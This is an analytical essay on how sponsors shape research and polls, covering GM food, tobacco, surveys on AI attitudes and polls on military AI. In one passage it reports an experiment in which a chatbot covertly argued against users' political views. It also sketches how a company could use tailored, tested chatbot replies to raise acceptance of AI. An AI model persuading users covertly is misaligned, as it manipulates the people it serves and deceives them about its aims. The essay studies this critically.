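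Some of these differences reflect real differences in opinion. People may well approve of a GM tomato that tastes better and disapprove of one that does not. The Abdulla experiment is the cleanest measure of the effect of wording alone, because only it gave different versions to random halves of a sample. Even its 7-point difference is about four times the gain from hiding four polls.

Sponsors can also combine the two methods, varying the wording and publishing only the best result. If five wordings would draw support of 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58 percent, the published figure will be about 58 percent. The drone company found support at 41, 44 and 58 percent. Three polls of 1,000 people with the same question and the same kind of sample could not have produced that spread by chance, so something else must have changed.

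The calculation covers only what a sponsor can hide by withholding some of several similar polls whose results differ by chance. A sponsor can hide much more by withholding a different kind of finding, as ICOSI did with METRA's result on prices.

### Whether funding proves bias

Defenders of sponsored research reply that a link between money and results does not prove bias. A drug company drops most weak drugs before the expensive trials, so its trials ought to succeed more often. A seed company is likely to test its best seeds. Freeman and colleagues report that people who favour accepting tobacco money make related arguments, saying that the quality of the work matters, not the origin of the funds, and that peer review ensures the work is valid.

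The evidence partly supports this reply. Guillemaud and colleagues split the 18-point gap in their crop studies into two parts. About 7 points came from the choice of topic. Articles with industry ties more often examined whether the crops worked, which usually produced favorable results, than whether insects would become resistant. About 12 points remained between articles on the same topic. (The parts add up to slightly more than the whole because they interact.) Guillemaud and colleagues say that even this remainder might reflect better crops or different methods. The results could also affect which ties are disclosed, if companies ask researchers not to mention their support once a study turns out badly.

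*Does the growing of Bt maize change abundance or ecological function*, a review of insect-resistant maize, found a negative effect on animals other than the target pests in studies with private-sector authors or funding, and no such effect in studies without them. Critics of industry would expect the opposite. Two articles supplied more than half of the private-sector data and were mainly responsible for the result, so it is weak evidence about companies in general, but it does show that sponsored researchers can report unfavorable findings.

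The passive smoking reviews are harder for defenders to explain. They summarised research on the same question, so the choice of a better product cannot explain why their conclusions differed. Cochrane's finding also weakens the claim that quality is all that matters, because the usual quality checks missed whatever made sponsored trials more favourable. Peer reviewers have the same difficulty, and Gilmore and colleagues note that research meant to distract from an industry's harms can be technically sound.

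Tobacco companies could still have found scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful and paid them to write, and those scientists need not have changed their minds or lied. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial selection. A company funds scientists whose views and methods suit it and does not interfere with their work. They publish more, win promotion and train students, which shifts the literature in the company's favour. So the defenders may be right that each scientist is honest, even if the research as a whole is misleading.

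Choices of method can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare studies of Facebook by its parent company's own staff with studies by collaborations between the company and outside researchers. One internal study of well-being accepted a result as a benefit if chance alone would produce it less than 10 percent of the time. Collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 American election used stricter rules that adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. One of them found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, which did not count as a real effect under the stricter rule but would have under the looser one. The stricter rule is good practice for a study that tests many outcomes. But a company that tolerates more uncertainty about benefits than about harms will seem to do more good than it does, even if it reports every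 calculation.

The reply is therefore correct about any single study. A sponsor's name cannot show that a result is false, but it affects how much the result should change a reader's mind. In the meat research, only 3 of the 78 studies with industry ties reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 207 of the 323 without ties. A favourable conclusion from a study with industry ties is close to what one would expect whatever the truth about meat, while an unfavourable one is surprising and deserves attention. For the same reason, the industry's own poll in Nevada is more convincing than an identical figure from the state.

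The argument that sponsors pick sound projects is much weaker for attitude surveys. A drug company can choose a better drug, but two sponsors who survey the same country in the same month are surveying the same public. If their results differ by more than chance, the cause must be whom they asked, how they asked, or what they told people first. These can all be honest choices. For example, the food industry asked about buying GM produce, while Rutgers asked about approving of it.

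## Who pays for studies of attitudes to AI

Universities, newsrooms, technology companies, consultancies and campaigners have all polled people on AI, so it is a good subject for comparing surveys by sponsor. Surveys by organisations that do not sell AI provide a baseline for judging the rest.

### What independent pollsters found

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys for Our World in Data, a research website with ties to the University of Oxford. He included only surveys of randomly selected people, which ruled out opt-in panels that anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

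In all five surveys more people took a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the gap depended on the question. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Nine percent were more excited than concerned, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, and 37 percent were equally both. Pew varied the order of the first two options so that neither gained from always coming first.

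For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked in September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and offered no middle option. Fifty-three percent expected more harm, 34 percent expected more good, and 13 percent gave no opinion. The negative share is almost the same as Pew's, but the positive share is nearly four times Pew's 9 percent. Supporters and opponents of AI could therefore each quote an accurate figure that suits them.

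Questions about speed produce a third pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast (76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. The 64 percent need not all be opponents of AI, since someone can be enthusiastic about it and still want it to arrive more gradually.

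Quinnipiac instead gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

The wording of the answer options matters even when the pollster is neutral. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans tick as many feelings about AI as they liked, 54 percent ticked "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical". Someone who uses AI every day and checks its answers might well tick "cautious".

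Independent pollsters also have to choose which result to headline. Quinnipiac led with the 73 percent who were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which combines 38 percent who were very concerned with 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. The blog Biofortified criticised Consumers Union for the same grouping over GM crops. Roser writes that 73 percent believe there is a risk of this happening, although Quinnipiac asked about concern. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

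In Pew's surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in December 2022 and 52 percent in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT had brought chatbots to a mass audience. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Pew shortened its question after 2021, but the answers barely changed between 2021 and 2022, so the new wording cannot explain the rise in 2023. Opinion changed most among young adults. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the concerned share among people aged 18 to 29 rose from 31 to 55 percent between 2021 and 2026, and the excited share fell from 25 to 11 percent.

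### Google's survey of 21 countries

Google, which sells AI products, has paid the polling firm Ipsos for three annual surveys on AI. For the third, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025.

The American part of the survey has a sound sample. Ipsos drew about 1,000 people from its KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits at random. It later used the same panel for the ABC News and *Washington Post* poll, one of Roser's five. Elsewhere Ipsos relied on online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people as they browse the web. Ipsos acknowledges that ordinary margins of error do not apply to such samples. Roser would have had to leave out every country except the United States.

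The detailed results from Ipsos (2026) include the question that Google used for its main finding. Respondents could say that, when they think about AI, they are excited about the possibilities, mostly excited but somewhat concerned about the risks, mostly concerned but somewhat excited, or concerned. There was no neutral option.

| Survey of Americans | Who ran or paid for it | Favourable | In between or no opinion | Unfavourable |
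|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025, excited or concerned | Research centre | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| Ipsos, autumn 2025, excited or concerned | Google | 33% | not offered | 66% |
| Pew, June 2026, excited or concerned | Research centre | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, good or harm | University | 34% | 13% | 53% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, pace | News agency and research body | 8% (too slow) | 27% (about right) | 64% (too fast) |

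The surveys in the first two rows were only a few months apart. Google's question produced 23 points more excitement and 16 points more concern than Pew's. If the whole difference arose because Google's question had no middle option, about three in five of the people who would have answered "equally" leaned towards excitement when they had to choose. Some of the difference may come from the words "possibilities" and "risks", which Pew did not use.

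Google's question is a reasonable way to learn which way undecided people lean, and it more than triples the favourable figure. Two-thirds of Americans in the Google-funded survey were still more concerned than excited.

Google presented the results on its public policy site in January 2026. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reported that "more than half of the public" worldwide was more excited than concerned, by 53 percent to 46. The figure for the United States, 33 percent, appeared near the end.

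The worldwide figure is roughly the average of the 21 national results, so Ireland counts as much as India. Excited people were a majority in ten countries, a minority in ten others and exactly half in Italy. The average was 44 percent across the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and the seven countries of Western Europe, and 65 percent across the other ten, which include Nigeria, India, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. With a different list of countries, Google could have announced either a minority or a large majority.

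Google also found that people prefer innovation to regulation, by 58 percent to 41. The two options were "fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" and "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation". The first option mentions advances in medicine, while the second mentions protection only for industries, not for patients, children or voters. Google's report from the previous year, *Our life with AI*, headed its chart of answers to this question "Innovation more important than regulation".

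Even with this wording, 44 percent of Americans chose regulation and 53 percent innovation. Quinnipiac asked about regulation in almost the opposite way. Eighty-six percent wanted to hold AI companies to independent standards on safety, even at the price of slower progress, and 9 percent did not. That question mentions a drawback, but few people will say they oppose safety standards. In the AP-NORC poll, people could rate each aim separately. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said so of promoting innovation. Americans seem to want both, with safety well ahead, which Google's chart does not show.

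Google described one survey result more broadly than the question supports. The company wrote that 69 percent of people wanted governments and technology companies to work together on using AI to help citizens reach public services. The figure matches the support for "Governments using AI to help citizens access public services", a question that does not mention companies. A separate question, on AI companies helping governments learn about AI, had 68 percent support worldwide and 55 percent in the United States.

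Google also reported that 74 percent of the public had confidence in technology companies to oversee AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Both figures can be accurate, since Google's survey covered 21 countries and Quinnipiac's covered only the United States. But in Google's survey, 58 percent of Americans said that technology companies were introducing AI "irresponsibly and not considering the consequences", and 36 percent said the companies were acting responsibly. Google's announcement left out both of these figures, but it also left out the worldwide result, which favoured the companies by 57 percent to 43, so the omission is not clear evidence of selective reporting.

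The announcement omitted other results that would have worked against it. Forty-four percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to lead to humanity's destruction by 2050, and 39 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely to create abundance for people to live on. Ipsos also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 10, how promising they found eight uses of AI and how concerning they found eight worries about it. Among Americans, the lowest-rated worry averaged 7.07 and the highest-rated use averaged 6.79, though the two scales measure different things.

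Surveys about AI in education show how the choice of respondents can produce a more favourable headline. In *Learners and educators are AI's new "super users"*, Gomes (2026), who works on learning products at Google, says the study was meant to measure how people around the world use AI. Gomes emphasises that learning had become the leading reason for using it. Google's announcement added that among AI users, 68 percent of students and 73 percent of teachers thought it had a positive impact on learning. When Ipsos asked Americans in general whether AI would improve student outcomes or worsen them by eroding skills such as critical thinking, 28 percent said improve and 67 percent said worsen.

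Still, the survey covered human extinction and had as many items on drawbacks as on benefits. It was published with its full wording and national results, so anyone could check the headlines against them.

Google drew much the same conclusion about AI as the American food industry's council had about GM food, writing that "familiarity with AI continues to create optimism". In its survey, 69 percent of AI users were more excited than concerned, compared with 29 percent of non-users. Here too, people may have used the technology because they already liked it, so the comparison cannot show how using AI affects anyone's opinion.

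According to Google, the share of Americans using chatbots rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025. If using AI raised excitement by 40 points, those new users would, on a rough estimate, have added 8 points to the national figure. Pew's excited share was 10 percent in both years. Pew's middle option would hide some of the movement, and bad news about AI may have cancelled the rest, but the American trend does not support Google's explanation.

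### Consultancies, think tanks and campaigners

KPMG, a consultancy that sells advice about AI to companies adopting it, helped to pay for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne. According to the funding statement in KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university funded the research, which the university team "conducted independently". Its stated purpose was to help policymakers and organisations understand public expectations and align with them.

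The team surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* leads with the finding that more than half were unwilling to trust AI. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, only 30 percent of Australians believed the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In Google's survey, 47 percent of Australians were more excited than concerned about AI, well above the American and Canadian figures.

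This does not rule out the possibility that KPMG's money influenced the study, since an unfavourable result is convincing evidence against a funding effect only when it hurts the funder. A consultancy, unlike a company that sells chatbots, can benefit from findings unfavourable to AI. The team also found that almost half of the employees who use AI at work admit to using it inappropriately. Such misuse, together with distrust of AI, gives employers a reason to buy help with training and governance. The study may still be entirely sound, and the university's control over it is a real safeguard.

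Pollsters have a commercial interest of this kind too. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 summary for business leaders and policymakers, says that trust is everything in the AI era and directs readers to the firm's guide to building it. Poll figures can also change when they are summarised. In one place the summary says that 44 percent of Americans strongly or somewhat oppose new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Further down, it says that 44 percent "strongly oppose" them, so one of the two statements is wrong if they describe the same poll.

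The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, urges governments to adopt AI quickly. One of its main donors is Larry Ellison, a co-founder of the software company Oracle, which profits from the spread of AI. In 2025 the institute worked with Ipsos on a study called *What the UK Thinks About AI*, subtitled "Building Public Trust to Accelerate Adoption". In the polling, more Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy than as an opportunity. The institute had little reason to soften that result, because it had already decided that people should come to accept AI and was proposing ways to overcome their distrust. The British government, which also wants faster adoption, has run its own repeated survey of attitudes to data and AI since 2021.

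Groups that want AI slowed or regulated commission polls for the same reason that Greenpeace paid for polls on GM food. The AI Policy Institute, an American group that campaigns for stricter rules, opened in 2023 with a YouGov poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. Three years later, AP-NORC found that 64 percent thought AI was moving too fast and 8 percent thought it was moving too slowly. The campaigners' figure is higher, but Quinnipiac, which does not campaign on AI, found that 77 percent wanted AI companies to slow down or stop. As with the Yucca Mountain repository, opposition is broad enough that the sponsor makes little difference to which side is ahead.

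Who pays for a survey affects what the sponsor claims the figure means more than it affects the figure itself. A preference for a slower pace is not support for any particular law, and people who want AI to slow down may also want the medicines developed with it. A campaigner who quotes the 64 percent but leaves out the half of Americans who call innovation highly important is doing what Google did with its question on regulation.

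### The comparison with tobacco

Critics often compare technology companies with cigarette makers. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the technology industry's dealings with universities are "eerily similar" to Big Tobacco's in the late twentieth century. They found that most computer science academics had received money from large technology companies or worked for them. When they showed drafts to colleagues, some could not see how funding might influence the direction of research and thought peer review was enough protection. In medicine, which also has peer review, company-sponsored drug trials still reach more favourable conclusions than other trials.

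*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence, and that similar calls about AI can have the same effect. Its main example is an article by seventeen researchers who wanted strong evidence before governments made major commitments on AI. Five of them, including Meta's vice president for AI research, had company ties that the article did not mention. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations.

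Like readers of the tobacco industry's economists, readers of that article could not tell that a writer had an interest. But ICOSI had picked the economists and their subjects, whereas Casper and colleagues offer no evidence that a company commissioned the AI article. People who work for companies can also sincerely want better evidence.

Undeclared ties seem to be common. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, while a database of scholarly work lists only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's funding. Some recipients may have published nothing from the funded work, so the gap is only a rough indication of the scale. They also point to internal research that became public only through leaks, such as Meta's findings on Instagram and teenagers' mental health.

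*The Grey Hoodie Project* concedes that its comparison with the tobacco industry is "polarizing and imperfect", because most people think that large technology companies have done more good than harm. Cigarettes kill when people use them as intended, and an honest tobacco scientist had few benefits to report, whereas AI has real uses in medicine and science, so a favourable study of it may be right. Universities also need the companies' data and computers, which is one reason why Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not call for a complete separation between universities and the companies.

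The industries also differ in what they say about danger. Cigarette companies publicly disputed that smoking was dangerous, while Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. AI companies may still warn of distant dangers while saying little about present ones, or prefer rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but neither would be like the cigarette companies' denial.

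The comparison is weakest for attitude surveys. Researchers need a platform's cooperation to study how it affects its users, but a university can survey the public about Google by telephone without Google's help. The five surveys that Roser compared are a check that doesn't depend on the companies' cooperation. However, what people type into AI products gives the companies information about attitudes that no university can match.

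### Persuasion by the product itself

Earlier sponsors could not use the technology itself to reach the public. The nuclear industry bought television time in Nevada, and British officials edited handouts. A chatbot, however, can discuss AI, or the laws that would regulate it, with the people whose acceptance its maker needs. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to look for information and 13 percent use them for news.

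*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI changed minds more effectively than the champions and was nearly three times as good as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people that tested whether a chatbot could change its users' political views without their noticing. For eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against its users' opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued its case openly.

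The small covert effect is reassuring, though a user who seldom mentions economic policy would have heard few of the arguments. The open effect is larger than the shifts that question wording produced in answers on nuclear power (7 points) and GM plants (16 points). Rewording the question changed people's answers but not their opinions, while the conversation changed what people thought, at least when the researchers measured it.

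Attitude research could make such conversations more effective. A survey like Google's ranks people's worries by country, including criminal use of AI, job losses and the loss of critical thinking. Message testing then finds the reply that best eases each worry. A poster shows everyone the same reply, but a chatbot can wait until a user mentions job losses, give the answer that worked on similar people, and try another if the user is unconvinced. The company could also test different versions on random groups of users, reaching far more people than any polling firm could afford to interview, and keep the version that worked best. It would learn more about people's objections from each conversation.

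None of these studies shows an AI company doing this, and it may be harder than persuading people about an economic policy. Distrust of the advertiser helped defeat the Nevada Initiative, and three-quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. Many would also object to the method. In Google's survey, 69 percent of Americans said they would rather miss out on helpful AI products than share personal information with technology companies.

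If a company did succeed in raising support for AI, an ordinary poll would not show that the company had caused the rise. This would be true even if the pollster drew a random sample, asked a fair question and published every answer, because the rise in support would be real. Google found that 86 percent of people who use AI a lot are more excited than concerned. They may be excited because AI has been useful to them, or they may use it a lot because they were already excited. Some may have formed their opinion partly by asking a chatbot. None of the survey's questions could separate these groups.

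## Studies of attitudes to military AI

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and defence companies all count as deployers because they gain if people accept military uses of AI. They need acceptance from citizens, who vote for governments and pay for the weapons, and from soldiers, who have to use them. Shoppers could refuse to buy GM corn, but taxpayers cannot refuse to buy a drone and soldiers cannot choose another supplier. Soldiers can, however, ignore a system or switch it off, so commanders have a practical reason to find out what they think of it.

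Most polling has been about lethal autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. They are a small part of military AI, which also includes surveillance, logistics and software that advises commanders. Public opinion about these weapons has unusual legal weight because the Martens Clause, a passage in the Hague Convention on the laws of war, encourages states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, cited the clause in a report calling for a ban on these weapons. A poll can therefore serve as evidence in a legal argument, so both sides have a strong interest in how pollsters word the question.

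### Carpenter, Horowitz and the public conscience

In May 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about military technology that could take humans out of lethal decisions altogether. She published the results in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) on the international affairs blog Duck of Minerva. Fifty-five percent opposed the weapons, 26 percent favoured them and 18 percent were not sure. In a second question, 53 percent supported the new campaign to ban them.

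Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Many of those who were "not sure" were wary, and one wrote that such a weapon was "dangerous enough with a human controller, let alone a robot". Supporters' most common reason was that the weapons would protect American troops.

Critics had accused campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to scare people. To check this, Carpenter ran a split-ballot test that gave some respondents that phrase and others "fully autonomous weapons". According to the university's announcement, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), the answers did not differ significantly. Wording had made more difference with GM food, where "biotechnology" drew fewer negative reactions than "genetic modification".

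The announcement also reported that 73 percent of active-duty troops opposed the weapons, a higher share than among civilians, but did not give the number of troops surveyed. Active-duty troops make up about half a percent of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 would normally include about five. Even 30 would mean a margin of error of 18 points. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what soldiers think, though it is a reason to survey more of them.

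In 2016 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a version of Carpenter's question and varied the context. Without context, 48 percent opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. Other respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, or were more effective than the alternatives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, reports that support reached 61 percent when the weapons protected soldiers and worked better, and 41 percent when they were offensive and no more effective. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

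Carpenter argued in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that Horowitz had tested only circumstances favourable to the weapons, leaving out civilian deaths, malfunctions and the danger that wars would become more likely. She wrote that he would have been the first to complain if she had described robots slaughtering civilians before asking her question. Her deeper objection was that conscience is what holds people back when an act would be useful, so telling respondents that a weapon is useful and counting how many drop their opposition does not measure conscience.

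Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wanted to know how arguments that politicians were likely to use would affect opinion, and he said most people knew too little about the subject to have a settled view. He also pointed to a weakness in Carpenter's question, since someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. He admitted that he had not tested a case in which autonomous weapons were definitely worse than others. He explained that Carpenter had already shown the public to be opposed, and he wanted to find out how firm that opposition was.

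Horowitz had a good reason for his design, but it limits his conclusion. He showed that opposition could weaken, but could not show how far it might harden. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues later filled part of this gap with a pre-registered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

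Horowitz and Carpenter disagreed partly over the difference between acceptance and acceptability. Horowitz studied what people would tolerate under given conditions, and Carpenter what they thought right. If the Martens Clause is about moral belief, as she holds, her open-ended question is more relevant to it. But a government deciding whether it could deploy such weapons without a public outcry would learn more from his study. Carpenter gave another reason for caution about polls that assume a weapon works. The political scientist Sarah Kreps had found that polls inflated support for drones by describing the strikes as legal and effective, though critics disputed both. Support fell when Kreps removed those assumptions, and again when the question mentioned civilian casualties.

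### The campaign's own polls

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, has commissioned polls since 2017. In the third, from the winter of 2020–21, Ipsos questioned 20,505 adults online in 28 countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gives the full wording. Respondents first read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of fully autonomous weapons. They then read that, unlike today's drones, these weapons would be "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention". Finally, they said how they felt about the use of such weapons in war.

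Sixty-one percent of respondents opposed the weapons, 21 percent favoured them and 17 percent had no opinion. The question describes the weapons accurately and avoids the term "killer robots". But it mentions a UN review, which suggests that something about the weapons is in doubt, and it names no possible benefit, such as fewer dead soldiers. A split-ballot test without the opening sentence would have shown whether that sentence affected the answers. Opposition was 6 points higher than in Carpenter's American survey, a modest difference given how much else had changed.

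Ipsos used the same wording in all three rounds, so the series can track opinion over time. Opposition rose from 56 percent in January 2017 to 61 percent in late 2018 (Ipsos 2019) and then stayed level. The list of countries grew from 26 to 28 between the last two rounds, so a small change means little. Ipsos warned that its samples in ten countries, including India, were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. India was the only country with a majority in favour (56 percent).

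The sponsor, Human Rights Watch, presented the result slightly more strongly. Its *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) gives the share opposed as 62 percent and adds that 75 percent of people "with a firm opinion" were opposed. Excluding undecided people raises the percentage opposed, but Human Rights Watch disclosed the exclusion and reported the share who were unsure.

The campaign also chose which countries to poll. For Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019), YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their own country "should work towards an international ban". None of the ten governments was then working for a new treaty, though all agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force. The campaign was evidently looking for governments it might persuade, and polling their voters was a way to do so. This is a legitimate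 use of a poll, and the choice of countries was no secret.

### Where opinion stands

Gallup, working with the American organisation Special Competitive Studies Project, asked about AI weapons in 2025, and Quinnipiac asked about AI and military targets in March 2026. At about the same time, the pollster Morning Consult ran two surveys for clients that had positions on AI policy. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) reports the results of the survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the questions and answers from the survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for rules on AI. The table shows these two surveys beside the earlier polls, including a 2018 survey by Brookings, a Washington research institute.

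| Survey | Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Taking humans out of lethal decisions | 26% | 55% |
| Horowitz, 2016 | Similar question, no context | 38% | 48% |
| Brookings, 2018 | Developing AI for warfare | 30% | 39% |
| Ipsos, 2020–21, 28 countries | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war | 21% | 61% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 39% | 48% |
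| Morning Consult for ITIF, February 2026 | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 62% |
| ARI, March 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide alone to take a life | 29% | 57% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

Opponents outnumber supporters in every row of the table, regardless of who asked. The 62 percent in the Morning Consult row combines 49 percent who favor researching the weapons but not deploying them and 13 percent who oppose even the research. Support tends to be higher when the question is about AI in weapons generally than when it is about machines that decide alone. ARI's question was flawed because it began "Do you believe", which calls for a yes or no, but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so some people may have misunderstood what they were agreeing with.

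Support for AI weapons increases when a question mentions rivals. In the Brookings survey, it rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were already developing such weapons. Seven years later, Gallup found a similar rise, from 39 to 53 percent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, gives firmer evidence because it included a comparison group. People who were told that rivals or allies were building the weapons were more supportive than people who were not.

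It can be fair for a pollster to mention China, since other countries do develop military AI and respondents may reasonably want to know that before answering. An opponent could reply that respondents should also hear about treaties. In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 Americans about an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, and majorities in both parties favoured it. People can consistently support both a ban and their own country's development of the weapons if they would rather nobody had them but do not want to be the only ones without them.

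The widest recent study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, in January 2026. The pre-registered survey asked about six uses of military AI, three that involved lethal force and three that did not. Within each group, the machine's role grew from advising humans to acting alone. Support was lower for lethal uses, and it fell as the machine took over more of the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

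People who saw AI in general as beneficial were the most likely to support its military uses, followed by people who favoured the use of force abroad. Moral objections to machines killing people mainly affected support for fully autonomous uses. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to be less supportive, but found that they were more supportive. They suggest that some respondents see a dangerous technology as one their country needs. A survey cannot settle whether this is the reason, but the finding casts doubt on treating concern about AI as a sign of opposition to its military use.

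Deployers also have a reason to care about attitudes to civilian AI. If liking chatbots makes people more willing to accept AI in the armed forces, a campaign promoting chatbots could increase support for military AI without mentioning weapons. However, Jungherr and colleagues measured both attitudes at the same time, so they cannot say whether changing one would change the other.

### Polls on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

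In late February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the AI company Anthropic to give the military broader access to its models or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

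Pollsters began asking about the quarrel within days. YouGov polled Americans for the *Economist* in early March. Change Research, a polling firm, asked 1,541 registered voters two different questions and reported both in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

| Survey, 2026 | Choices | Company may set limits | Government or military prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF, February | Company may restrict uses, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% |
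| YouGov for the *Economist*, March | Company may restrict uses, or the military may use tools as it wants | 44% | 25% |
| Change Research, March | Company decides, both compromise, or the military may use the technology | 42% | 17% |
| Change Research, March | Side with Anthropic, or with Hegseth | 47% | 31% |

When Change Research offered compromise as an option, 23 percent chose it. Naming the two sides moved many people towards one or the other, and party loyalty probably explains much of that. Democrats sided with Anthropic over Defence Secretary Hegseth by 78 percent to 4, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 to 14. Among voters from military families, 44 percent sided with Anthropic and 35 percent with Hegseth.

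In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67 percent say that companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even when the government disagrees. Support was 14 points lower when the question set the company's limits against full military access. ITIF's press release opened with the higher figure but also gave the lower one. ITIF has an interest in the result because technology companies are among its funders, but the *Economist* and Change Research found the same side ahead.

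Few respondents knew much about the dispute. In ITIF's poll, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about it and 12 percent had heard a lot. This supports Horowitz's warning that respondents may be forming an opinion during the interview. The results also depend on whether they include people unaware of the dispute. Morning Consult reported that half of those aware of it regarded punishing Anthropic as government overreach, but elsewhere in the same memo gave 47 percent without saying who that figure covered. The lower figure probably covers all adults.

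Demand Progress (2026), an American campaign group, found that 53 percent of voters thought the government should not be able to force AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations. The Pentagon wanted use for any lawful purpose, which is close to unrestricted access but sounds less extreme. That wording would have been more exact and would probably have won more support for the government.

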